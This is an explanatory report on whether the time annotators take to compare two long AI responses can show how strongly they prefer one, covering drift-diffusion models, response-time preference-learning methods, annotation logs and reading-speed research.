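# Confounds in timing human judgments of long AI-generated responses

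## What does the clock record when someone compares two AI responses?

Pairwise comparison is the usual way to find out what people think of text from a language model. An annotator reads a prompt and two AI responses, then records which response is better. The software often records a time as well. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they like one option much more than the other, so *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats the time of a choice as a promising extra signal. The time might show how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. But an annotator comparing two responses of several hundred words has to read them, may have to wait for them, and often has to fill in a form, and the recorded time can include all of this.

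### The task and its uses

Paid annotation can involve a lot of work. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a conversation and two candidate responses from different AI models. They then rate the pair on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or mark both responses as invalid. After that, they write a justification of 10 to 50 words. The instructions encourage them to check facts online, and three to five people judge each pair independently.

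Raters do less on public "arenas" such as compar:IA, a French government site studied in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for one or call it a tie, can add tags such as "complete" or "superficial", and learns the models' names only afterwards. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a similar site that turns its votes into a public leaderboard (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026).

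The choices have two main uses. One is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an AI response and returns a score. Developers fit it so that the texts people chose score higher than the texts they rejected, and the score then stands in for human judgment while they train the language model itself. The other use is to rank whole models against each other. Both commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score *r* and sets the probability that A beats B at

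P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the votes to rank ten language models with a version of this formula. On their scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. They then gave the votes to the AI agents that had trained those models, to use in a second round of training.

### What a bare choice leaves out

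If a person picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, nobody can tell from the two picks which preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and explains why the strength matters. An AI system may have to choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. In an illustration with invented numbers, the mediocre result is worth 0, the catastrophe is worth −100, and the risky action has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the good result is worth 0.5, the risky action has an expected value of about −0.5 and the system should play safe. If the good result is worth 5, the expected value is about +4 and the system should take the risk. People's choices are identical in both cases, since they pick good over mediocre and mediocre over catastrophic.

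Preference strength also helps a reward model with pairs that nobody has judged. If annotators strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, then B probably beats C. Repeated votes can supply some information about strength, because a model that wins nine votes in ten gets a wide score gap under Bradley–Terry. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that large training sets typically include each comparison only once.

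On many forms, annotators report directly how strong their preference is. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often discard this stated strength, keeping only which text was "chosen" and which was "rejected". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, common practice is still to train on the ordering, with ratings often kept as metadata. Stated strength also has problems of its own. In the data of Wang and colleagues, one annotation vendor's ratings clustered around −2 and 2, while another's clustered around 0. They suspect that the first vendor trains its annotators to give firmer verdicts, though easier prompts in the second vendor's share could also explain the difference.

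Response time looks attractive because recording it takes no extra effort from the annotator and nobody has to interpret a scale. The drift-diffusion model assumes that when people decide, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. For people who decide this way, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) derives that choices and times together provide information that choices alone cannot. But the derivation counts only decision time, from when the evidence starts to build up until it reaches a boundary.

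### The parts of latency

Latency here means the time from the display of the material to the recorded choice, which papers often call response time. For example, a person might be shown a 60-word prompt and two AI responses of 400 and 700 words, or 1,160 words in all. That is on the long side, since AI responses in the *HelpSteer3* data average 1,695 characters (roughly 280 words), but lengths vary a lot and a 400-word response is not unusual there.

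For this pair, or any other, the latency is a sum:

latency = waiting + reading the prompt + reading the first AI response + reading the second + re-reading + weighing + completing the form + time away

Decision time is the time an annotator spends weighing the two responses against each other. The rest of the response time is non-decision time. Researchers hope to infer preference strength from decision time, but the log usually records only the total.

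| Part | In the example pair | What could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Both texts may still be arriving on screen | A log of when each text arrived |
| Reading the prompt | 60 words | Tracking of the eyes or the mouse |
| Reading the first AI response | 400 words | The same |
| Reading the second AI response | 700 words | The same |
| Re-reading | Any return to a text before the choice | The same, with the order of visits |
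| Weighing | Setting one text against the other | Nothing does so directly |
| Completing the form | A strength rating, a written reason | Separate timestamps for the choice and the submission |
| Time away | A phone call, another browser tab | Records of inactivity and window switches |

Label Studio, a widely used annotation tool, keeps a typical log. HumanSignal's *Member performance dashboard*, part of the tool's documentation, defines "lead time" as the time from the opening of a task until the annotator clicks Submit or Update. It includes idle time and adds up across sessions if the annotator leaves and comes back. The documented export format has one lead time per annotation, in seconds, along with timestamps for when the annotation was completed or changed. If an annotator reads half of the example pair, leaves the tab open over lunch and then finishes, the lead time includes the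 lunch break. It also includes the time spent filling in the form. Strictly, latency ends with the choice, and time spent writing a justification afterwards should not count, but the two can't be separated if the log records only the submission time.

Each vote in the public Arena data has a timestamp, a language and a task category, but no voter identity, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). An analyst therefore cannot use these data to check whether a slow vote came from someone who usually votes slowly.

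Some systems measure individual parts of the recorded time better. The compar:IA server logs how long each AI response took to generate, from the request to the arrival of the last piece of text. Among identical prompts entered by several visitors, many of them short questions, Chen and colleagues found that newly generated answers took a median of 4.3 seconds, and a quarter took more than 20 seconds. Generation time is not quite the same as waiting time, since visitors can read the text as the model writes it.

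Measuring the time spent reading and re-reading requires special equipment or a workaround. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The mouse's path showed how long each person spent on the prompt and on each AI response, and whether they went back. Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials, so re-reading is too common to ignore. The material was fairly short, with the prompt and both responses together averaging 356 words and reaching 825 at most. Some pilot participants complained that using the mouse slowed them down.

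Even that record does not separate weighing from reading. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of an AI response than at its start, and more in the response they rejected, which suggests to de Langis and colleagues that people often make up their minds partway through a text. If so, some of the weighing happens during the reading, and there is no point where one stops and the other begins. The sum above then accounts for the total time but does not describe a sequence of separate stages.

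Comparing long responses also takes far longer than the choices Kaufmann and colleagues use to illustrate their method, which take between 1.2 and 2.3 seconds. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators making a plain choice between two long AI responses took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, after outliers were dropped to limit the effect of breaks and distractions. When annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked, the average was 455 seconds. Weighing two long texts surely takes more than a second or two, but that time would have to vary a lot from pair to pair to be visible in a total of that size.

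MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, records a single annotation time that covers the comparison itself, strength ratings, judgments on separate qualities such as truthfulness, and written justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues used this time to order comparisons by preference strength and trained reward models on the ordering. The models did about as well as models trained on a random ordering. Kaufmann and colleagues think the extra form fields may have hidden the link between comparison time and preference strength. This is plausible, but their experiment does not separate that explanation from others.

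### Noise and confounds

Non-decision time includes both noise and confounds. Noise varies from one comparison to the next regardless of the pair or the preference, so it averages out. A sticky mouse button that delays one annotator by three seconds on the example pair will delay another by three seconds on some other pair, and over enough annotators every pair's average rises by about the same amount. A confound changes latency for a reason other than preference strength, and collecting more data doesn't remove its effect. Everyone who reads the example pair in full has to get through 1,100 words of AI responses, so a hundred annotators would produce a reliably long average time for it even if they all found the choice easy.

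"Averages out" needs some care, because it takes many judgments of the same pair. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that weighing time varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 5 seconds and has a correlation of −0.6 with preference strength, while pure noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The correlation between total latency and strength is then

−0.6 × 5 / √(5² + 60²) ≈ −0.05.

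Averaging over four annotators per pair halves the noise and brings the correlation to about −0.10. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and *HelpSteer3* has three to five, so noise alone could hide most of the signal in data like these.

A confound is worse because it can also create a correlation where none exists, or reverse one. This happens when the factor that adds time is correlated with preference strength. Length is an obvious candidate. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round that Huang and colleagues collected. If a large gap in length also tends to make the preference stronger, strong preferences will come with more reading and longer latencies, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

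The possible confounds in the recorded time include the length of the texts, how much of them the annotator reads, where they are on the screen, and how fast they appear. The rating form, any fact-checking, interruptions, and the annotator's expertise, practice and tiredness may also affect it.

Most of these add time, but skipped reading reduces it, and two groups of researchers interpret very short times in opposite ways. On the preference-strength view, a five-second choice on the example pair would be a sign of a strong preference, while the other group would discard it as too fast. Huang and colleagues count a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, and *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) excludes every rating completed in under 10 seconds.

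## Why should a fast choice mean a strong preference?

A very short response time can indicate a strong preference only if we have some reason to expect people with strong preferences to choose quickly. The usual reason comes from the drift-diffusion model. Psychologists first used it to study memory and perception, and researchers later applied it to choices between foods, sums of money and advertisements. It gives formulas for how often people pick the better option and how long they take. Most methods for learning preference strength from response times use those formulas.

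### How the model works

In the model, someone who slightly prefers option A to option B receives noisy evidence over time about which is better and keeps a running total of it. The total starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours A and falls when it favours B. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, first, and B if it reaches a lower boundary, −a, first. The decision time is how long the total takes to reach either boundary.

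After t seconds the total is

E(t) = v·t + B(t),

where B(t) is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of t. The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence builds up. It is proportional to the difference in utility, meaning how much more the person values A than B, so the size of v is the preference strength. The boundary, a, stands for caution, since a person with a higher boundary needs more evidence before choosing.

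With v = 0.2, the total has moved only 0.2 towards A after one second, on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Leaving the boundaries aside, there is a 42% chance that the evidence so far points to the wrong option. With v = 1 that chance is 16%. Stronger preferences therefore make people both faster and more consistent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the simplest version of the model, in which

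mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When v = 0, the mean decision time is a². Even a completely indifferent person eventually chooses, because the noise alone carries the total to one of the boundaries.

For a person with a = 1.5, the formulas give:

| Drift v | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of the time |
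|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better option) | 2.25 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.2 | 65% | 2.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 1 | 95% | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.75 s | 0.43 s |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.50 s | 0.24 s |

The mean times for v = 0.2 and v = 1 differ by 0.8 seconds, which is less than either standard deviation in the last column, so a single fast choice could easily come from the weaker preference. Because speed and strength are linked only on average, an analyst who wants to infer strength from speed needs either repeated choices on each pair or some way to pool different pairs.

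### Combining choices with times

The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with 2av as the gap between the two scores. A reward model that learns only from choices therefore learns the product of preference strength (v) and caution (a). Response times add information because they depend on a and v differently.

Code each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B. The mean choice is then the probability of A minus the probability of B, which works out as tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

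mean choice / mean decision time = tanh(av) / [(a/v) · tanh(av)] = v/a.

The tanh cancels, leaving preference strength divided by caution, or v/a. In the row for v = 1, the mean choice is 0.905 and the mean time is 1.36 seconds, so the ratio is 0.67, which matches 1/1.5. For one person with steady caution, v/a puts all the pairs in the right order and shows how many times stronger one preference is than another. The time in the denominator has to be decision time, because any reading time left in it makes the ratio too small.

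The ratio helps most when choices are nearly unanimous. Suppose the person with a = 1.5 chooses twenty times from a pair with v = 2 and twenty times from a pair with v = 3. Most likely, all forty choices go to the better option, in which case the choices alone don't show that the second preference is 50% stronger. The mean times are 0.75 and 0.50 seconds, with standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.05 after twenty choices, so the difference would probably be visible in the times.

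Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look identical, but a customer may skip one product instantly and pause over another. In their analysis, the information from choices alone is proportional to a²(1 − tanh²(av)). With a = 1.5, this falls from about 2.1 to about 0.001 as the strength of preference, v, rises from 0.2 to 3. When the analyst also uses decision times, the corresponding quantity depends on the mean decision time, which falls only from 2.2 to 0.5 over the same range. The times added little for weak preferences in their simulations, since a person who picks A 65% of the time already reveals the strength of the preference by choosing inconsistently.

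Using the speed of a choice to measure the strength of a preference suits reward modelling quite well in principle, because when one AI response is plainly better, the votes will be much the same whether it is somewhat or vastly better.

### Evidence from short choices

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from people choosing snacks. In a common design, participants rate familiar foods one at a time and then choose between pairs of them. The gap between two ratings estimates preference strength independently of the choice and its timing. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had people choose between real foods under high or low time pressure. They compared four versions of the model, and one with seven parameters accurately accounted for both choices and response times in both conditions. This supports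 the general idea that people accumulate evidence, but it is weaker support for the simple formulas above, which have far fewer parameters and so can fit fewer patterns of data.

John Clithero's 2018 experiment tested whether a model could predict people's choices in a new task, which is harder than fitting choices they have already made. As Li and colleagues describe it, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with one fixed reference snack, answering yes or no ten times per snack. Clithero fitted a drift-diffusion model to these answers and then tested it on a separate task, in which the same people chose between pairs of snacks. According to the paper's title, response times improved out-of-sample predictions, and Kaufmann and colleagues give better prediction of this kind as one reason to use response times.

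Li and colleagues refitted the simple model to Clithero's data and to data from two other food experiments. In one, by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), people chose between two snacks. In the other, by Smith and Krajbich (2018), each option was a gamble with an equal chance of getting either of two foods.

| Experiment | People | Mean boundary a | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clithero: one snack against a reference, yes or no | 31 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
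| Krajbich and colleagues: two snacks | 39 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |
| Smith and Krajbich: two gambles over foods | 42 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |

Since mean decision time can't exceed a², a participant with these average boundaries would weigh the options for at most about 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1 seconds respectively. Non-decision time, spent seeing the options and pressing the key, was well under a second. That was still about a quarter of the total for the hardest choices, and more for easy ones, even with nothing to read. Non-decision time also doubled between the simplest display and the one with four foods. Part of that increase may reflect different participants and equipment, but more material should also take longer to take in.

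Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, used several experiments to test whether the link between response time and strength of preference is strong enough to tell individuals apart, despite everything else that affects response times. When everyone had chosen the same option, they could rank people by response time and use the ranking to predict those people's choices in other problems. This is the closest laboratory parallel to what reward modellers want, because the choices agree and only the times differ. Response times also helped to predict whether someone would reverse a choice on seeing the same problem again. In the slides *Response Times in Bargaining*, Konovalov (2019) calls the pattern "slow indifference" and illustrates it with samples of 30, 41 and 39 people.

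Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Card and colleagues (2024) found that journal editors take longer over a submitted paper when its quality makes the decision close. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) found that eBay sellers' response times to an offer depend systematically on how they perceive its value. An editor has far more to read than someone choosing a snack, and presumably spends much of the delay on other things, so the pattern can be detectable even in very noisy response times. But a pattern that appears in the average over many decisions may still be too weak to help interpret a single one.

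### What times can reveal without the full model

The v/a formula depends on a particular kind of noise and on fixed boundaries. In *Time Will Tell* (working paper 2018, journal article 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer ask what response times can reveal under weaker assumptions. They start from the problem that even the direction of a preference may be uncertain if the noise is lopsided.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that A feels better than B by 1 unit on 60% of occasions, while B feels better by 3 units on the other 40%. The person mostly chooses A, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so on average they value B more. Someone who saw only the choices would get the preference backwards, but the response times would show that the choices of B are much quicker.

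The theorem assumes that the difference in value a person feels between A and B on any occasion is the true difference plus noise, which can have any shape as long as it averages zero. It also assumes that the person chooses faster when the felt difference is bigger. Under these assumptions, if for every time t the person has chosen A by then on at least as many occasions as B, the person truly values A at least as much as B.

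Bigger felt differences produce faster choices, so a person chooses A by time t exactly when they feel a difference of at least s in favour of A, for some threshold s that depends on t. The condition therefore means that, at every threshold, a difference of at least s in favour of A is at least as probable as one in favour of B. Adding up the gaps between these two probabilities over all thresholds gives the average felt difference, so that average can't be negative. Since the noise averages zero, the average felt difference equals the true one. In the invented example, B leads among the fast choices and A leads overall, so the condition fails in both directions and nobody can draw a conclusion from it.

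Stronger assumptions about the noise let an analyst infer more from response times. If the noise is symmetric, the analyst can infer preferences between options that the person never compared directly. If it is also the same for every pair, so that only the utility difference matters, the analyst can predict how often the person would choose each option. Standard drift-diffusion models always satisfy the basic condition.

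The theorem has two limits for annotation. It concerns which option is better, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) points out, but the aim here is to measure how much better. It also assumes that strong preferences produce fast choices, which is the link in question. A constant non-decision time does not affect the result, because the theorem's condition compares times within a single pair. Adding ten seconds to every choice in the pair would change nothing, but adding ten seconds to some and forty to others could change the answer.

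### Caution, instinct and fast mistakes

Some people choose slowly because they are careful, so a slow choice need not mean a weak preference. Suppose one annotator has a drift (strength of preference) of 1 and a boundary (level of caution) of 2, while another has a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1.5. Both take 1.9 seconds on average. Judged by response time, their preferences would seem equally strong, although the first annotator's is twice as strong.

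Within the model, an analyst can tell the two annotators apart from repeated choices, because the first picks the better option 98% of the time and the second 82%. Choices give the product av, and the ratio of choices to times gives v/a. Multiplying the two gives v² and dividing them gives a², which separates strength from caution. Li and colleagues tried a published estimator that combines the two this way, but it performed less consistently in their simulations than the plain ratio. The ratio was enough for their purpose because they only needed to rank one person's options.

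The reply works only if many choices share the same boundary. If each annotator judges a pair once, and annotators differ in caution, the crowd's choices and times don't determine each person's boundary, a. A person's caution can also change, for instance when a deadline approaches or pay depends on speed. An analyst can partly account for differences between annotators by comparing each person's times only with that person's other times, but this doesn't correct for changes within a session.

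A different objection is that fast and slow choices might come from different mental processes. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan describe a tradition in economics, associated with Ariel Rubinstein, that uses response times to separate instinctive choices from reasoned ones. On this view, an annotator who instantly picks the AI response with neat headings may be reacting to its appearance, and the speed would be weak evidence of how highly the annotator would rate the text after some thought.

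Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, challenged other researchers' argument that if people make one kind of choice faster, that kind must be intuitive. They reanalysed two sets of data and found that neither kind of choice was systematically faster once they allowed for preference strength. They could also reproduce, remove or reverse an earlier correlation between speed and selfishness by changing the options on offer, so people looked intuitively selfish or intuitively generous depending on which choices were easy.

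This result supports the preference-strength interpretation, which explained the data better than its rival. It is also a reason not to infer a single cause from response times when other causes could produce the same pattern. Krajbich and colleagues could separate the explanations because they had an estimate of preference strength that didn't come from response times. An annotation tool's log usually has no comparable estimate except the annotator's stated preference strength, if the form asks for it.

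Fast mistakes are another difficulty. In the simple model, with a fixed drift and boundaries at equal distances from the start, wrong choices take as long as right ones on average. Real people often make errors faster than correct choices when a task is hard. Modellers can account for this by letting the starting point vary, so that the person sometimes begins close to the wrong boundary and reaches it quickly. But then either a head start or a strong preference can produce a quick choice. Comparing two long answers to a difficult question is a hard task, so some of the fastest choices are probably made in haste.

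### Algorithms that learn from response times

Several recent methods turn the v/a identity into a way of fitting models. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan give the most general version. If z is a choice coded as ±1 and t is its response time, the expression t·x²/2 − z·x is smallest at x = z/t. For a single comparison that ratio is far too noisy to use. But x can be the output of a model with the same parameters for every pair, and minimising the sum over many comparisons then pools them. (ResponseRank, by contrast, uses only the order of the times.)

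They tested their method on an existing dataset in which people chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40. The average error was 6%, and the model predicted better with response times than without them. Including response times also lowered the estimate of how much people discount future money.

Li and colleagues studied an algorithm that selects which comparisons to show a person, with the goal of identifying their favourite option in a fixed amount of their time. The comparisons come in several rounds, and after each round the algorithm estimates the utilities and drops the options that look worst. To estimate the utilities, it divides the average choice for each pair by the average time, then fits a linear regression of the result on the features of the options. Li and colleagues tested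 the algorithm on simulated choices and times, which they generated from drift-diffusion models fitted to each participant in the three food experiments. Including the times led to fewer wrong answers about the favourite, but the simulated data followed the drift-diffusion model perfectly.

Most pairs in AI training data appear only once, so they have no average time to divide by. *Preference Learning with Response Time* addresses this case. With a = 1, the identity means that the mean choice equals r·t, where r is the preference strength and t is the mean decision time for that pair. One could estimate t with a separate model and fit r to match the choices, but any error in t would then go straight into r. The paper therefore adds a correction. If Y is the observed choice, T the observed time and r′ a rough first estimate of strength, the method minimises

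(Y − (T − t)·r′ − r·t)².

When r′ is right, the correction exactly offsets any error in t on average. When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining error is proportional to the product of their errors, so errors of 10% in each leave an error of about 1%. In one synthetic test with a = 1.5 and 2,000 pairs, the mean squared error was 18.4 for a model fitted to choices alone, 12.3 for one that also used times without the correction, and 9.8 for one that used times with the correction. The paper also uses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images with prompts. For this dataset, the researchers treated an existing model's scores as the true preferences and simulated both choices and times from them.

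Two papers from 2026 deal with people who have different preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a few examples of a new person's choices and asks it to predict the next one. In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. The paper also tests the method on the real choices and response times of the 42 people in the food-gamble experiment. With 16 examples per new type of person, adding response times raised accuracy modestly, from 63% to 71% for unfamiliar types and from 68% to 71% for familiar ones.

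*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) considers anonymous annotators who each make a single choice. If six people slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, the votes favour A while the average preference may favour B. This is the same lopsided-noise problem, but across people instead of occasions. The paper's method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, roughly a/t for a very fast choice and close to zero for a very slow one. If all annotators share the same boundary, the weighted average equals the average preference strength.

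They tested this on the money dataset, which has 13,793 choices by 98 people, each between a smaller sum today and a larger one after 1 to 365 days. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate from choices alone was already close to the target, with a cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.994, or an error of about 6.5 degrees. The method improved the similarity to about 0.998, or an error of about 4 degrees.

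The method also has to estimate the shared boundary, and it relies on the fastest responses to do so. Echenique and colleagues prove that if people differ in caution, the method's basic estimator converges to the boundary of the least cautious people. In an annotation project, a few people who click through quickly could therefore determine the boundary estimated for everyone. Echenique and colleagues call such differences "not harmless" and suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each task type or interface.

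| Method | Whose times | What people compared | Treatment of non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated, from models of 112 participants | Snacks, or gambles over foods | Constant for each person |
| *Preference Learning with Response Time* | Simulated | Pairs of AI-generated images | Known in advance |
| *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* | Simulated, then real times from 42 people | Gambles over foods | No separate term |
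| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated, then real times from 98 people | A sum today or a larger sum later | None in the main method, a constant in an extension |

None of these tests includes response times from people comparing two texts. The real response times come from choices between options that people can take in at a glance, such as a few foods or a sum of money paid after a delay.

Li and colleagues also tested the algorithm without the non-decision time, using the whole response time instead, and it made very little difference. But in their simulations each person's non-decision time was constant, and the averages were below one second. Adding the same amount to every response time shrinks the estimated strengths without changing the order of the options, so an algorithm that only looks for the favourite can still find it. Their result doesn't cover an addition that varies from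 pair to pair. They also warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention wanders.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* acknowledges that non-decision time in language tasks may depend on the text. Its appendix concludes that a small error in the assumed non-decision time has only a tiny, higher-order effect on the result. This seems too optimistic, because the correction works when the error is confined to the estimate of the mean time, t. If the assumed non-decision time is too low by d seconds, that estimate and every observed time T are both too long by d. These errors cancel in the term T − t, and the method returns r·t/(t + d) instead of the preference strength r. For a decision that takes one second, missing one second of reading halves the estimated strength.

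Echenique and colleagues expect longer AI responses to be harder to parse and compare. They suggest treating length as a feature that affects the drift, which their linear model already allows. But a feature in that model pushes the drift towards one option or the other. If length pushes it towards B, it slows the choice for people who prefer A, speeds it up for people who prefer B, and makes B win more often. A term in the drift can't represent reading time, because reading 700 words takes time whichever response the annotator chooses.

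## How much of the time is reading?

An annotator who carefully compares two long AI responses probably spends most of the time reading. Psychologists have measured reading speed for more than a century, so the reading time for a given pair is fairly easy to estimate. It is far larger than the differences in decision time that the drift-diffusion model predicts.

### How fast people read

The usual reference for reading speed is a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University. It combined 190 studies of 17,887 people aged 17 to 60, who read silently for pleasure or comprehension (Warren, 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person’s reading speed*). They averaged 238 words per minute, well below the 300 that people often quote. *Does reading speed matter?*, a page from the education-monitoring project SCOPE, gives the same average for English non-fiction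 and puts most adults between 175 and 300. People read fiction slightly faster because its words are shorter on average.

Brysbaert left out studies in which people had to memorise the text or do something else demanding with it. Comparing two AI responses is arguably similarly demanding, since the annotator must keep the first in mind while reading the second. An annotator who reads every word may therefore be slower than 238 words per minute, though one who skips parts will finish sooner. Average speeds in the reviewed studies also varied widely for very short passages, from just over 100 to nearly 400 words per minute, but were closer to the overall average for longer texts.

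Reading speed also varies a lot between people. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers, nearly all of them students or graduates, on six texts of about 150 words each. The mean was 252 words per minute, but the slowest person read at 129 and the fastest at 878. The middle half fell between 204 and 276.

The same people were also inconsistent from text to text. The reliability of a person's average speed over the six texts was 0.55, where 1 would mean perfectly stable differences between people. By the standard formula, that implies a correlation of only about 0.17 between people's speeds on any two texts. Some of the inconsistency may come from the timing method, because a researcher stopped a watch when participants said over Zoom that they had finished. Still, the low correlation suggests that an annotator's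 speed on one short text is a poor guide to their speed on the next.

Nobody reads fast enough to make reading time negligible. In 2016, Keith Rayner and four other psychologists reviewed the evidence on speed reading. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, they concluded that skilled readers average 200 to 400 words per minute and understand less as they speed up. Eye movements take up no more than 10% of reading time, so apps that avoid them by flashing words one by one in a fixed spot can save little time. The most effective "speed readers" are good skimmers who already know the subject.

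The highest confirmed reading speed with comprehension in SCOPE is about 800 words per minute, which people reached in a laboratory with words appearing one at a time. At that speed, the example pair from the first section, with its 60-word prompt and AI responses of 400 and 700 words, would take 87 seconds to read. In five seconds, a person would read 67 words, barely more than the prompt. Someone who chooses between these two AI responses in five seconds hasn't read them, even if their preference is strong.

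### What changes the rate

Time pressure makes people read faster and understand less. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, had 39 people read texts with limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds. With 30 seconds, people read at 191 words per minute, skipped 39% of the words and answered 59% of multiple-choice questions correctly. With 90 seconds, they read at 166 words per minute, skipped 31% and answered 83% correctly. They went back to earlier words much more often when they had more time. Reading the example pair would take 364 seconds at the faster speed and 419 at the slower, so a deadline could cut the latency by 55 seconds without any change in preference.

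Reading speed also depends on what the reader wants from the text. In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 360 native English speakers as they read newspaper articles on a screen and answered a question about each paragraph. The half who saw the question before the paragraph spent an average of 23.1 minutes on the articles, while the half who saw it only afterwards spent 28.9 minutes. Those times work out to roughly 315 and 250 words per minute, including a few articles that everyone read twice.

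An annotator who has just read a prompt asking for one specific fact is in much the same position as the people who saw the question first. If the prompt asks for an essay, the annotator has no single sentence to look for. Two pairs of equal length but with different prompts could therefore take quite different times to read. A 20% saving, as in this experiment, would be 58 seconds on the example pair.

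Huettig and Ferreira (2022), in *The Myth of Normal Reading*, argue that no single way of reading is normal, because people adapt to the purpose, the genre and the device. They list average rates on standard reading tests from 130 to about 300 words per minute. An average of 238 words per minute is useful for a sense of scale, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant and subtract the implied reading time from every latency.

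Difficult text takes longer to read per word. Bai and colleagues describe how people look longer at rare words and go back more often in ambiguous sentences. If plainer wording saved 20 milliseconds per word (an invented figure), the example pair would take 23 seconds less to read. Plain text can also be shorter. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compares how 638 adults read original and simplified newspaper articles. The simplified paragraphs had about a fifth fewer words. Annotators may well prefer plain writing, in which case difficulty affects both how long they take and which response they choose.

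Reading on a screen instead of paper affects speed less, or at least less predictably. *Middle-schoolers’ reading and lexical-semantic processing depth* describes earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting slower reading on paper, some slower reading on screens, and some no difference. In *Reading Rate and Comprehension for Text Presented on Tablet and Paper*, a study of Arabic readers, speeds on the two differed by less than 3%. But in *Reading digital- versus print-easy texts*, students who preferred digital sources took an average of 71 seconds on paper and 40 on screen. Annotators nearly always use a screen, which makes it less certain how well older, paper-based rates apply to them. The medium shouldn't distort comparisons between pairs unless people switch devices.

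All these rates are for continuous prose. AI responses often contain code, tables and bulleted lists, where word count is a poor guide to reading time. An annotator might trace a ten-line function several times to see whether it works, or look at only one cell of a large table. Headings and lists may also help people find the part they want, which would make a well-formatted response quicker to judge than an unformatted one of the same length.

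### Reading time in seconds

The example pair's 1,160 words take 292 seconds to read at 238 words per minute. Someone who reads at 300 words per minute needs 232 seconds, and someone who reads at 175 needs 398. Two annotators within the ordinary range can differ by 166 seconds on the same pair because of reading speed alone.

Some AI responses are much longer than the ones in the example. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, had practising attorneys compare legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. In a quarter of the comparisons, one document was at least 962 words longer than the other, so the longer one had more than 962 words.

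| Material | Words | At 300 wpm | At 238 wpm | At 175 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompt and two AI responses in de Langis and colleagues' experiment | 356 | 71 s | 90 s | 122 s |
| Two AI responses of average length in the *HelpSteer3* data, without the prompt | about 560 | 112 s | 141 s | 192 s |
| The example pair with its prompt | 1,160 | 232 s | 292 s | 398 s |
| The longer document alone, in a quarter of Yang and colleagues' comparisons | over 962 | over 192 s | over 242 s | over 329 s |

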